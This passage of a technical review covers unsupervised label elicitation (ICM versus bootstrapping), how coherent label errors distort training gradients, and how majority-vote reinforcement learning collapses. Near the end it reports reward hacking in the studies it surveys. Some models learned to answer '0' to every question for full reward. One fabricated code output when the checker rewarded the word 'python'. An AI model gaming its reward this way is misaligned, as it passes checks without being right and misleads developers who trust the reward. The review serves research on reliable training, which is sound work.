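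The author-gender task shows how sensitive the gap is to such details. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy of about 65% without examples and 80% with gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%, and suggest that the prompt format may be part of the reason for the difference. When the gap is only 3 points, one point of accuracy changes the share of the gap that a method closes by a third. Random labels made the model significantly worse on this task than no examples, but one round of bootstrapping was enough to match gold labels.

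The test conditions were also favourable. The training sets were roughly balanced between True and False, every example had an objective answer, and no property of the data was more prominent to the model than the intended one. The bootstrapping procedure takes advantage of the balance by filling its prompts with equal numbers of each label. If only 5% of claims were true, the model might not mark enough claims True, or most of those labels might be wrong. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports that every method it tested did significantly worse on datasets without these advantages.

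The low-compute methods also made poor use of larger datasets. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many training examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about 10 percentage points. The low-compute methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

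The collapses occurred when the model labelled 512 examples, trained on them, and then labelled the next 512 with its updated parameters. The likely cause is confirmation bias. Labelling everything once before training avoided the collapse, but the extra data didn't help. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that a model learns something new from a large set of gold labels, whereas training on its own labels can only bring out what it already knows. Sonnet's gain from 5,000 human labels fits this explanation.

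They did not test ICM on the larger sets, so it might do better there. Wen and colleagues' first reward model was trained on nearly 400,000 pairs and beat its human-supervised counterpart, which is weak evidence that ICM could. But ICM itself labelled only 6,000 of those pairs, and noise in the human preferences may explain most of the difference between the two reward models.

### Failed reproductions

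Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to run ICM with the code Wen and colleagues had released. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, roughly chance, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65% and then slowly fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that they had used the same settings for their published results, and other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

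Stopping the search at its peak would have given good Alpaca labels, but a developer without gold labels can't tell when accuracy peaks. In the tests of bad starting labels, a few early mistakes did only moderate harm, whereas this collapse came after the search had already found mostly correct labels.

One of the original coauthors had earlier replicated the findings on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with separate code, which makes it less likely that the published results were a fluke. The cause of the failed runs is still unclear. The January 2026 revision of the paper added GPT-4o's labels and CCS as baselines, but neither helps explain the collapse or shows whether bootstrapping would do as well.

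A developer could run the search several times and keep the highest-scoring set of labels, without needing any gold labels. This would help if collapsed labels scored lower than good ones. Shrivastava and colleagues don't report the scores of their failed runs, and an all-True labelling can outscore a correct one when the constraints are too weak.

### The cost of searching

Each step of ICM recalculates mutual predictability, which takes one forward pass (one run of the model on one prompt) for every example labelled so far. If the search adds one label at every step, the labelled set contains *n*/2 examples on average, so labelling all *n* examples takes at least about *n*²/2 passes. For 256 examples, that is 256 × 128 = 32,768 passes. Bootstrapping takes one pass per example in each round, or 768 passes for three rounds. Doubling the dataset quadruples the number of passes for ICM but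 only doubles it for bootstrapping.

The search usually needs more than one iteration per label. In a test with 128 examples, Wen and colleagues measured an average of 2.0 iterations per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on maths. The first version of their paper reported these numbers as forward passes, which would mean ICM needs about as little compute as bootstrapping, but the revision corrects them to iterations. At the same rates, 256 examples would take roughly 66,000 forward passes on Alpaca and 128,000 on maths, not counting the extra scoring needed to repair contradictions.

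The passes are also longer, because every prompt includes all the other labelled examples. If the software starts from scratch on each prompt, the 32,768 passes process about 5.6 million examples, while three rounds of bootstrapping, with 0, 8 and 128 examples in the prompt, process about 36,000. Reusing computation between similar prompts would reduce both figures.

Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to run ICM on 256 examples with the 70B model and four H200 chips, Nvidia processors for data centres. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples per prompt labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, and versions with up to 32 per prompt took a few minutes. A developer can reduce the computation ICM needs by splitting the data. At one step per label, ten searches of 256 examples take about 330,000 passes in total, compared with 3.3 million for a single search of 2,560. But each search then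 has less data in which to find a pattern, and any of the ten could collapse.

### Moral judgements and opinions

Most of the original tasks have answers that a developer could check. In the 2026 conference paper *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements. They used four base models (the two Llama models, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B) and counted a label as correct if it agreed with human annotators.

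On 2,024 everyday judgements from Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Without examples, the smaller Llama had been only slightly above chance. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models. However, Alizadeh and colleagues describe the human-label baseline as fine-tuning chat models, whereas they fine-tuned base models on ICM's labels, so the type of starting model may account for some of the difference.

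They also used ETHICS, a set of short scenarios grouped by type of moral reasoning. The table shows accuracy on two of those types, without examples and with ICM.

| Model | Commonsense morality | Utilitarian comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% → 86% | 52% → 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% → 96% | 49% → 60% |

In the utilitarian items, the model judges which of two experiences is more pleasant. For example, an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother ends either with him giggling or with him tired enough to nap. ICM improved accuracy on these items only to 60% for the smaller models, and from 76% to 82% for the larger Llama. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difficulty of weighing consequences. People's judgements of pleasantness may also vary more than their judgements of obvious wrongs, which would give the model a less regular pattern to find.

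The study's result on social bias is harder to interpret. The study combines 38 human rights with 213 social identities to produce 8,094 statements, such as that women have the right to equal pay, and counts every failure to affirm a right as an error. The error rate was 4.1% with ICM, compared with 11.97% for base models and 9.85% for chat models. But a model that marked every statement True would have an error rate of zero. Since ICM can collapse into giving every statement the same label, the lower error rate doesn't show that the model became less biased. A fairer test would include false statements about each group, so that giving the same label to everything would produce many errors.

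Alizadeh and colleagues show that base models can reproduce many common moral judgements, but they did not try bootstrapping or random labels, so their results don't show that ICM is needed to get those judgements.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) includes a better control. Feng also co-wrote the original ICM paper. The researchers used ICM to label claims about how most people in a given country would answer survey questions, covering 13 countries and 180 questions. They ran the search from several random starts and kept the highest-scoring set of labels. A base model produced the labels, and its chat version then used them as examples when predicting answers to other questions. The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B.

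| Labels in the prompt | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9% |
| Random | 61.4% |
| As accurate as ICM's but less coherent | 67.0% |
| ICM | 71.7% |
| Gold | 70.9% |

Random labels made predictions slightly worse here, so the format of the examples can't explain the gain. ICM's labels also beat other labels of equal accuracy by about 5 points, which is consistent with Wen and colleagues' ablation. (Mahbub and colleagues' discussion gives the lead as roughly eight points, but their results for the separate parts of the data average to the figures in the table.) A chat model is already trained to answer questions, which may be why randomly labeled examples did less for it than for the base models in the earlier tests.

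The method was less reliable across models and countries. Of the six models tested, only Llama 3.1 70B fully matched gold labels on the country questions, and most of the others achieved about half to two-thirds of the possible gain. OLMo-3 7B did worse with ICM's examples than without any on three of four datasets. Even with Llama 3.1 70B, predictions for Nigeria and Russia did not improve significantly, and those for Brazil got worse.

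Four gold labels, chosen where the model was least certain, raised accuracy for Nigeria by 33 points to 70%. With four labels chosen at random, accuracy was 42%. All of these runs used the same random seed, so some of the difference may come from run-to-run variation in the search. Mahbub and colleagues also did not compare ICM with bootstrapping. Each search took 4 to 6 hours.

### Choosing a method

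Bootstrapping with constraints is the best default for a few thousand short examples. It is cheap enough to run several times, and it has come close to gold labels on every dataset in the original ICM study. The evidence supports some variation by type of data:

| Dataset | Method to try first | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of replies to rank | A few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning on predictions that satisfy the constraints | Without constraints, the labels can become uniform |
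| Maths verdicts | Two rounds of bootstrapping with constraints | One round adds little |
| Common misconceptions | Several rounds of bootstrapping | Leaked gold labels may have inflated the published scores |
| Author traits, such as gender | One round of bootstrapping with constraints | Random labels do harm |
| Opinions of a known group | ICM, keeping the best-scoring of several runs | Nobody has compared it with bootstrapping |
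| Tens of thousands of examples | Gold labels, if they are available | Repeated self-labelling can collapse |

ICM is worth using mainly when bootstrapping falls clearly short on a gold sample and the dataset is small enough to search more than once. If the examples are so long that only a few fit in a prompt, the developer can bootstrap with those few or use the fine-tuning version of ICM. None of these methods is suitable when the model doesn't connect the task with the property the developer wants. For example, ICM did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun.

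## Which remaining label errors harm training

Some wrong labels will remain whichever filtering method a developer uses. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the number of wrong labels matters less than their error coherence, which is how much they push the model in the same direction. For example, a hundred labels that all reward short answers teach the model to give short answers, while the effects of a hundred labels that each reward a different arithmetic mistake mostly cancel out.

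One study used reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and a solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The gold label is the reference answer, and the self-generated label is the majority vote over the 16 solutions.

### How one label changes a model

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, that measure how much a small change in that parameter would improve the training objective. Like an arrow, it has a direction and a length. Training software computes a gradient for each example in a batch, adds the gradients together, and moves the parameters a small step, called the batch update, in the direction of the sum.

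In Wilson and colleagues' setting, a solution's weight in the gradient is its reward minus the average reward for the same problem. If 4 of 16 solutions match the label, each matching solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25, so the update makes the matching answer more likely. If all 16 get the same reward, their weights are zero and the problem adds nothing to the gradient.

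Because all problems share the same parameters, a step that helps with one also changes the answers to the others. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a step along a problem's own gradient changed the output on that problem less than twice as much as an equal step along another problem's gradient. In a batch of 128, the problem's own gradient is combined with 127 others. If those were unrelated to one another, its own gradient would account for about 1.5% of the change in its output. Wilson and colleagues measured only 0.13%, presumably because the gradients partly point the same way and add up to a larger total. The share was below 1% on all three models they tested with batches of 64 to 128 problems, but between 3% and 30% with 8 problems, so the argument doesn't hold for very small batches.

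A wrong label has little influence even on its own problem. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority vote but some correct solutions. The update based on majority votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems, because the other problems in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Call the batch update from gold labels G_gold and the update from self-generated labels G. Wilson and colleagues split G into a part along G_gold and a part at right angles to it:

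G = (1 − β) G_gold + E⊥

The number β is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that the self-generated labels fail to deliver. E⊥ is the sideways part, and its length divided by the length of G_gold is the misdirection, *R*. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + *R*²)

A cosine of 1 means the updates point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. Shrinkage below 100% does not change the updates' direction and works like a lower learning rate, while misdirection teaches the model something else.

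Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how arrows add up. For *n* arrows of typical length *s* and average alignment ρ,

(length of the sum)² = *ns*²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the arrows are unrelated, ρ is zero and the length of the sum grows only with the square root of *n*. If they share even a slight direction, it eventually grows in proportion to *n*. Applying this formula to the errors and to the gold gradients, then dividing, gives Wilson and colleagues' Proposition 2:

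*R*² = ε × (*s*ₑ² / *s*_g²) × (1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (*B* − 1)ρ_g)

- *B* is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong label.
- *s*ₑ is the typical length of one problem's error, meaning the sideways part of the difference between its self-generated and gold gradients.
- *s*_g is the typical length of one problem's gold gradient.
- ρₑ is the average alignment between the errors of different problems, and ρ_g is the average alignment between their gold gradients.

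Suppose 30% of the labels in a batch of 256 are wrong, errors and gold gradients are equally long, and ρ_g is 0.022, the value for Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with a correct majority. If the errors are unrelated, *R*² = 0.3 / (1 + 255 × 0.022) = 0.045, so *R* is about 0.21. The table compares this case with errors aligned at 0.045, assuming no shrinkage.

| Labels wrong | Alignment of errors | Batch size | Misdirection | Cosine |
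|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 256 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0 | 256 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 0.045 | 256 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0 | 2,560 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.045 | 2,560 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Doubling the number of unrelated errors does less damage here than giving the original errors a slight common direction. A larger batch almost eliminates the misdirection from unrelated errors, but it can't reduce the misdirection from aligned errors below ε(*s*ₑ/*s*_g)√(ρₑ/ρ_g), or about 0.43.

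The proposition is an identity about sums of arrows, so it holds for any labels. Determining whether real label errors are aligned requires empirical evidence.

### Random flips and a rule based on length

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting gold rewards in two ways on the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped a similar number by a rule, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

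Comparing the results requires a correction because even two gold updates computed on different problems agree only partly, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84 depending on the model. The correction divides the agreement between the two kinds of update by the square root of the product of each kind's agreement with itself. For majority vote, that gives 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or 0.997. The result estimates the cosine between the average updates, and sampling error can push it slightly above 1.

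| Reward | Solutions with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10% | 1.003 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 31% | 1.036 |
| Length-based flips | 10% | 0.773 |
| Length-based flips | 20% | 0.287 |
| Length-based flips | 31% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Self-certainty vote | 23% | 0.975 |
| Reward model | – | 0.982 |

The error rates here are shares of solutions, whereas ε in Proposition 2 is a share of problems.

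The result for random flips follows from simple algebra. If each reward flips with probability ε, a correct solution receives an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one receives ε. The difference is 1 − 2ε, so 20% random flips reduce the average update to 60% of its size without changing its direction. This part of the experiment is mainly a check that the measurements work.

The length rule is more informative. With 20% of rewards flipped, it turned the update by about 73 degrees. With 31% flipped, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction, giving a negative cosine. Misdirection alone can't cause that, so the flips must also have shrunk the part of the update along the gold direction by more than 100%, which reversed it.

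The self-certainty vote picks the answer in which the model is most confident overall. It gave more wrong rewards than the 20% length rule but changed the direction of the update by only 13 degrees. The vote and the reward model both scored slightly but measurably below 1, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to both methods favoring a certain kind of response on every problem, such as a confident one.

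The damage from label errors depends on how closely the errors align with one another, how large they are, and how much of their common direction lies along the gold update. Alignment between errors doesn't predict the damage by itself, since the reward model's errors were more aligned (0.054) than the length rule's (about 0.043 at the 20% rate), yet the reward model's updates stayed close to gold.

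### Why wrong majority votes do so little damage

This is partly because a wrong label produces few wrong rewards. If the right answer is 5 and the majority label is 50, a solution whose answer is 12 earns nothing under either label. Only solutions whose answer is 5 or 50 get the wrong reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a case in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training but 92% of the rewards were. True/False verdicts don't have this protection, because when there are only two possible answers, a wrong label makes every reward wrong.

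The remaining errors were also unrelated to one another. On Qwen3-4B-Base, their average alignment was at most 0.0004 before training, about the same as for random rewards. For all five models tested, the corrected cosine between majority-vote and gold updates was 1 within the margin of error.

These comparisons leave out problems on which every solution earned the same gold reward. Gold labels don't change the model on those problems, but majority votes still do. When Wilson and colleagues included them, 92 of the 256 in the batch, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The cosine on that batch works out to about 0.89, compared with 0.93 without them. The corrected cosine hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to be unrelated as well, but a single batch contains more such errors than the main results suggest.

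*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates wrong majority-vote labels by cause. Sometimes the model's most common answer is right, but a small sample happens to produce a wrong majority. In other cases the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority of five samples is wrong 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples is wrong only about 2% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, going from five samples to 101 raises the chance of a wrong label from 68% to about 98%.

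Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the trained model's error. One term in this limit is the share of questions whose most common answer is wrong, and neither more samples nor more questions reduce it. The limit is a worst case because it counts these errors in full, whether or not they have anything in common. Wilson and colleagues' measurements suggest that the limit is too pessimistic for mathematics. It may be realistic for subjects with widespread misconceptions, where one false belief can produce wrong answers to many questions.

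Label errors caused by unlucky sampling are unrelated from one question to the next, so they should largely cancel out. Wang and colleagues still target these errors with their training method, which makes more cautious updates when the votes are split. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. They concede that a developer generally can't detect a confident wrong majority without outside information.

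### What happened in training

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with gold labels and once with majority votes, on the same problems in the same order. Although the updates were similar, the two models did not perform equally well on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Measure | Before training | Majority votes | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in single-sample accuracy | – | 0.237 | 0.262 |
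| Majority accuracy over 64 samples | 0.747 | 0.772 | 0.845 |

Training on majority votes achieved most of the gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy. It mainly made the model give its most common answer more consistently.

Training also corrected some of those common wrong answers. Of the 66 hardest problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong, 13 (20%) had a correct majority answer after training, compared with about 7% from resampling alone. These problems were not in the training run, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

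Wilson and colleagues doubled the batch for the majority-vote run to 512 problems, which should have helped close the gap after 10 steps if unrelated errors within each batch were causing it, but the gap remained. Errors that build up from step to step may be part of the reason. Over nine steps, the errors of different updates had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for gold updates, and they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Nine steps are too few to show how much this matters in a long run.

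Older labels were also worse for training. At step 20, the researchers relabelled the same solutions with majority votes from the original base model. These labels were almost as accurate as fresh ones, correct on 33% of problems compared with 35%, but they delivered only 63% of the gold update, against 98% for fresh votes, and misdirection rose from 0.24 to 0.29. This suggests that labelling a dataset once and training on it for a long time is risky. Relabelling is also risky, since repeated self-labelling caused collapses in Shrivastava and colleagues' tests.

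The evidence from training is narrow. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for at most 26 steps, with two runs per reward. These runs are too short to show the collapse that can occur in long majority-vote training. The model is also from the Qwen family, and some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21 points, compared with 29 for gold rewards. Finally, the cosines describe raw gradients, but most developers use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step and so can change the update's direction.

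The measurements come from reinforcement learning with new solutions at every step. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of verdicts averages gradients within a batch in the same way, but the model trains on each wrong label again with every pass through the data. The result doesn't carry over to labels used as examples in a prompt, where no gradients are averaged. In prompts, random errors did more harm than ICM's errors at equal accuracy.

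### Other evidence on random and structured errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion about random errors from a model of the whole training process. The outcome depends on

*J* = 1 − share of wrong solutions rewarded − share of correct solutions rejected

If *J* is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. When both error rates equal ε, *J* is 1 − 2ε, which is also the factor by which random flips shrink Wilson and colleagues' update.

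Random errors can still harm training in practice. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in a study with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the original model. In another study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although *J* was still 0.4. The averaging argument concerns the direction of an update and doesn't guarantee that a particular model trains stably on a weaker and noisier signal.

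If the errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct for the shrinkage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes one correction that subtracts the share of wrong solutions that are rewarded from every reward, then divides the result by *J*. With 10% of wrong solutions rewarded and 20% of correct ones rejected, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Correct solutions then earn 1 on average, and wrong ones earn 0. This and a related correction brought results close to those from training on clean rewards.

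A correction of this kind can't repair misdirection, because it treats all solutions with the same reward alike, whether or not their errors share a pattern. This may partly explain why one failed in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the model's own wrong answers as labels. With half the labels wrong, the correction did not do meaningfully better than standard training, even when given the true error rate. None of the four other algorithms tested matched the results of training on clean labels either.

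Zhu and Kang also found that earlier work reporting good results from entirely wrong labels had used a set in which at least 16% were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checking software didn't recognise an equivalent one. When they removed the correct labels and trained on the rest, accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with clean data, and no better than when the model was rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

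This seems to contradict Wilson and colleagues, since a wrong majority vote is also one of the model's own mistakes, but when every label is wrong, there are no correct ones to outweigh the errors. Zhu and Kang's labels were also fixed, and the model went through them three times, whereas Wilson and colleagues used fresh votes and too few problems to need repeats. The harm was much smaller with fewer wrong labels. With 10% wrong, accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, within the sampling error of a 500-problem test, although accuracy kept falling as the share of wrong labels rose. Zhu and Kang did not measure whether the errors were aligned, so their results don't show how much of the loss came from misdirection and how much from shrinkage.

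Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest training experiment on structured errors, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers and introduced one kind of error at a time into an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Structured errors do not always cause lasting harm either. Rejecting correct solutions that used a common formatting symbol only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid the symbol.

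Rewarding solutions for containing a particular word did much more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that OLMo3-7B's final accuracy was 64% when the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly", compared with 86% with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1%, because the model wrote imitation code and made up the code's output. Such errors also become more frequent as the model learns to trigger them, which Wilson and colleagues' analysis of a single update doesn't capture.

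In another test, Egashira and colleagues started with a checker that accepted answers close to the right one, whether too high or too low. They then made it stricter by accepting near misses on only one side. This reduced the number of wrong answers rewarded at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The rewards had previously favoured neither direction, but after the change they consistently favoured errors on the accepted side.

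### What a filter should remove

A filter can make a set of labels more accurate and still make the training update worse. Suppose 30% of the labels in a batch of 256 are wrong, half of them favouring long answers and half favouring short ones. The two kinds of error pull in opposite directions, so their average alignment is close to zero and misdirection is about 0.21. The developer then adds a filter that catches every error favouring short answers, and refills the batch. The share of wrong labels falls to 18%, but if the remaining errors have an average alignment of 0.045, misdirection rises to 0.28.

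Filtering by agreement carries a similar risk because it keeps the mistakes that the model makes consistently, which are more likely to share a cause. The labels it removes are those with split votes, where errors are often random and would mostly have cancelled out. This may do little harm in mathematics, because even consistent mistakes seem to differ from problem to problem. For questions about common misconceptions, the labels that pass could be more accurate on average but also more damaging.

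More labels can make up for noisy ones only when the errors are unrelated, because errors that share a pattern don't average out. The developer has to remove the pattern, even if that means discarding more correct labels than a confidence threshold would.

For a preference task, this favours discarding pairs whose preferred reply changes when the two replies swap places, which removes a shared preference for whichever reply comes first. That check misses a preference for longer replies. To reduce that preference, the developer could balance the training set so that the longer reply wins about as often as the shorter one within each type of question. This makes sense only if length has little to do with quality, because otherwise balancing introduces a shared error of its own.

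If the errors are scattered, a strict filter may not be worth the data it discards. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 25–39% of the answers an automatic checker accepted were correct. Using the checker's verdicts to give some votes more weight improved on ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 comparisons, but using them to discard answers made the results worse.

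## Using agreement as a reward: how models learn to pass without being right

A filter acts on labels the model has already produced. If a developer keeps the answers that most samples agree on and trains on them, the wrong answers in that set don't change during training. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the model at every step for agreeing with itself. Each update then makes the model more likely to produce whatever earned the reward, and the updated model produces the next round of answers and votes. Training can therefore raise *b*, the rate at which wrong answers pass.

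### Majority-vote reinforcement learning

The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced by Zuo and colleagues in 2025. "Test-time" means the model trains on the same questions it has to answer, without their gold labels, though developers also use the method on ordinary training sets. At each step, the model writes several solutions to a question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. As in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, solutions that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and the update makes the matching answer more likely. The updated model then writes new solutions, which determine the next label.

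He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this does to a single question. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.) If a share *p* of the model's solutions end in the most frequent answer, the training objective is at its best when that share becomes

new share = *p*e^(1/β) / (*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

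where β sets the penalty for moving away from the model's current behaviour. With β at 1, the update multiplies the weight of the rewarded answer by e, about 2.72, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time, the right one 35% of the time, and various others 20% of the time.

| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Others | Chance that 16 samples miss the right answer |
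|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% | 11% | 3% |
| 2 | 86% | 9% | 5% | 22% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 55% |

A real update moves the model only part of the way, so the table exaggerates how quickly the model changes. The last column shows why the damage is hard to undo, because once the right answer stops appearing among the samples, even a reward based on gold labels cannot reinforce it.

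In a vote over 16 samples, the right answer would win about a third of the time at the start of training, but only about 1% of the time once the wrong answer's probability has reached 69%. When two answers are close in probability, chance results in a few early votes can decide which one the model ends up favoring.

The theorem in He et al. covers the case in which the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its share. In the limit, the model gives that answer every time. He et al. call this sharpening, because training strengthens the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong.

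### Why accuracy rises first

Training only does harm on the question in the table, but if the model is reasonably good, its most frequent answer to most other questions in the dataset is right. On those questions, sharpening turns a correct answer that the model gives 60% of the time into one it gives nearly always. These gains can also spread, because questions share parameters. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues found that wrong majority labels in mathematics have so little error coherence that they mostly cancel out in a large batch.

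The early gains can be large. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) ran TTRL with Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of maths questions. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% on AIME 2024, from 33.1% to 52.3% on AMC competition questions, and from 59.1% to 80.4% on MATH-500. Training on the same questions with gold labels produced 62.7%, 82.6% and 90.8% respectively. Those figures are an upper bound, since a model that trains on the answers to its own test can memorise them.

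To see where such gains come from, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong. The researchers then trained the model separately on six problems where the most rewarded solution was usually wrong, and tracked its answers to two problems outside the training set. Both answers changed from wrong to right.

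The choice of test problems favoured this result. The model had learned to solve the same two problems when trained on them directly, so it already tended to be more confident in correct answers. A broader test had a similar outcome, though. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained it on majority votes. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved.

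Some of this improvement may have little to do with the labels. He et al. cite an explanation in which the model first learns the expected output format and later loses the linking words that its reasoning depends on. Qwen models can also improve with random rewards, so a gain from wrong labels doesn't prove that the model has learned to reason better.

### From agreement to a single answer

According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a condition for this training to keep working is that the majority answer is more accurate than a single sample at every step. Sharpening gradually removes that advantage. When the model gives one answer 95% of the time, the majority vote nearly always matches a single sample, so the model can learn little more from it.

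The model can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed this in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on science questions with majority votes. Its scores improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model was ending its solutions with "0" whatever the question. It correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both solutions then gave 0 as the final answer and earned the full reward.

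*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a nearly identical case, in which a model calculates that a sum is 142 and then gives 0 as its answer. In both examples, the model could still do the calculation, but training had changed the last line, the only part counted in the vote.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the majority labels rose briefly during training and then fell to near zero. The reward climbed quickly to its maximum, so a developer who saw only the reward would have noticed nothing wrong. The solutions also became shorter, whereas with gold labels they became longer.

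He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on gold labels on three competition tests. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tried five kinds of self-generated reward, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size for updates, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly all the settings eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

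A rise in the majority share, the fraction of samples that give the majority answer, is an early but ambiguous sign of trouble. When Yang, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, the share rose much faster with majority votes than with gold labels. Accuracy stopped improving around step 125, soon after the share had reached its limit. But the share also rises with gold labels, because a model that has learned the right answers gives them consistently. To catch the "0" collapse without gold labels, a developer can count how often the same final answer appears on unrelated questions. That check won't detect a model that has settled on a different wrong answer for each question.

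Models differ greatly in how long they can train with agreement as the reward before they fail. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, improved steadily with majority votes on both maths and science. In experiments by He and colleagues, the base model of Llama 3.1 8B failed within 40 steps and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. For a version of the Qwen model already trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout the run.

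He and colleagues propose choosing a model for ordinary reinforcement learning by how many steps it trains before its rewards collapse, meaning that fewer than 1% of them agree with gold rewards. For seven models, with settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the count ranged from 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training with gold labels. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs. Its definition of collapse relies on gold rewards, although He and colleagues describe the test as needing no gold labels. A developer without gold labels would need another way to recognise the collapse.

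Majority-vote labels are harder to trust when a model also writes the questions. In R-Zero, a 2025 system that He and colleagues describe, one model earns a reward for writing problems on which another model's confidence is close to 50%. These problems are neither too easy nor too hard to learn from, but their majority labels are fairly likely to be wrong, so rewarding useful questions tends to make the labels less accurate.

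### Rewarding confidence

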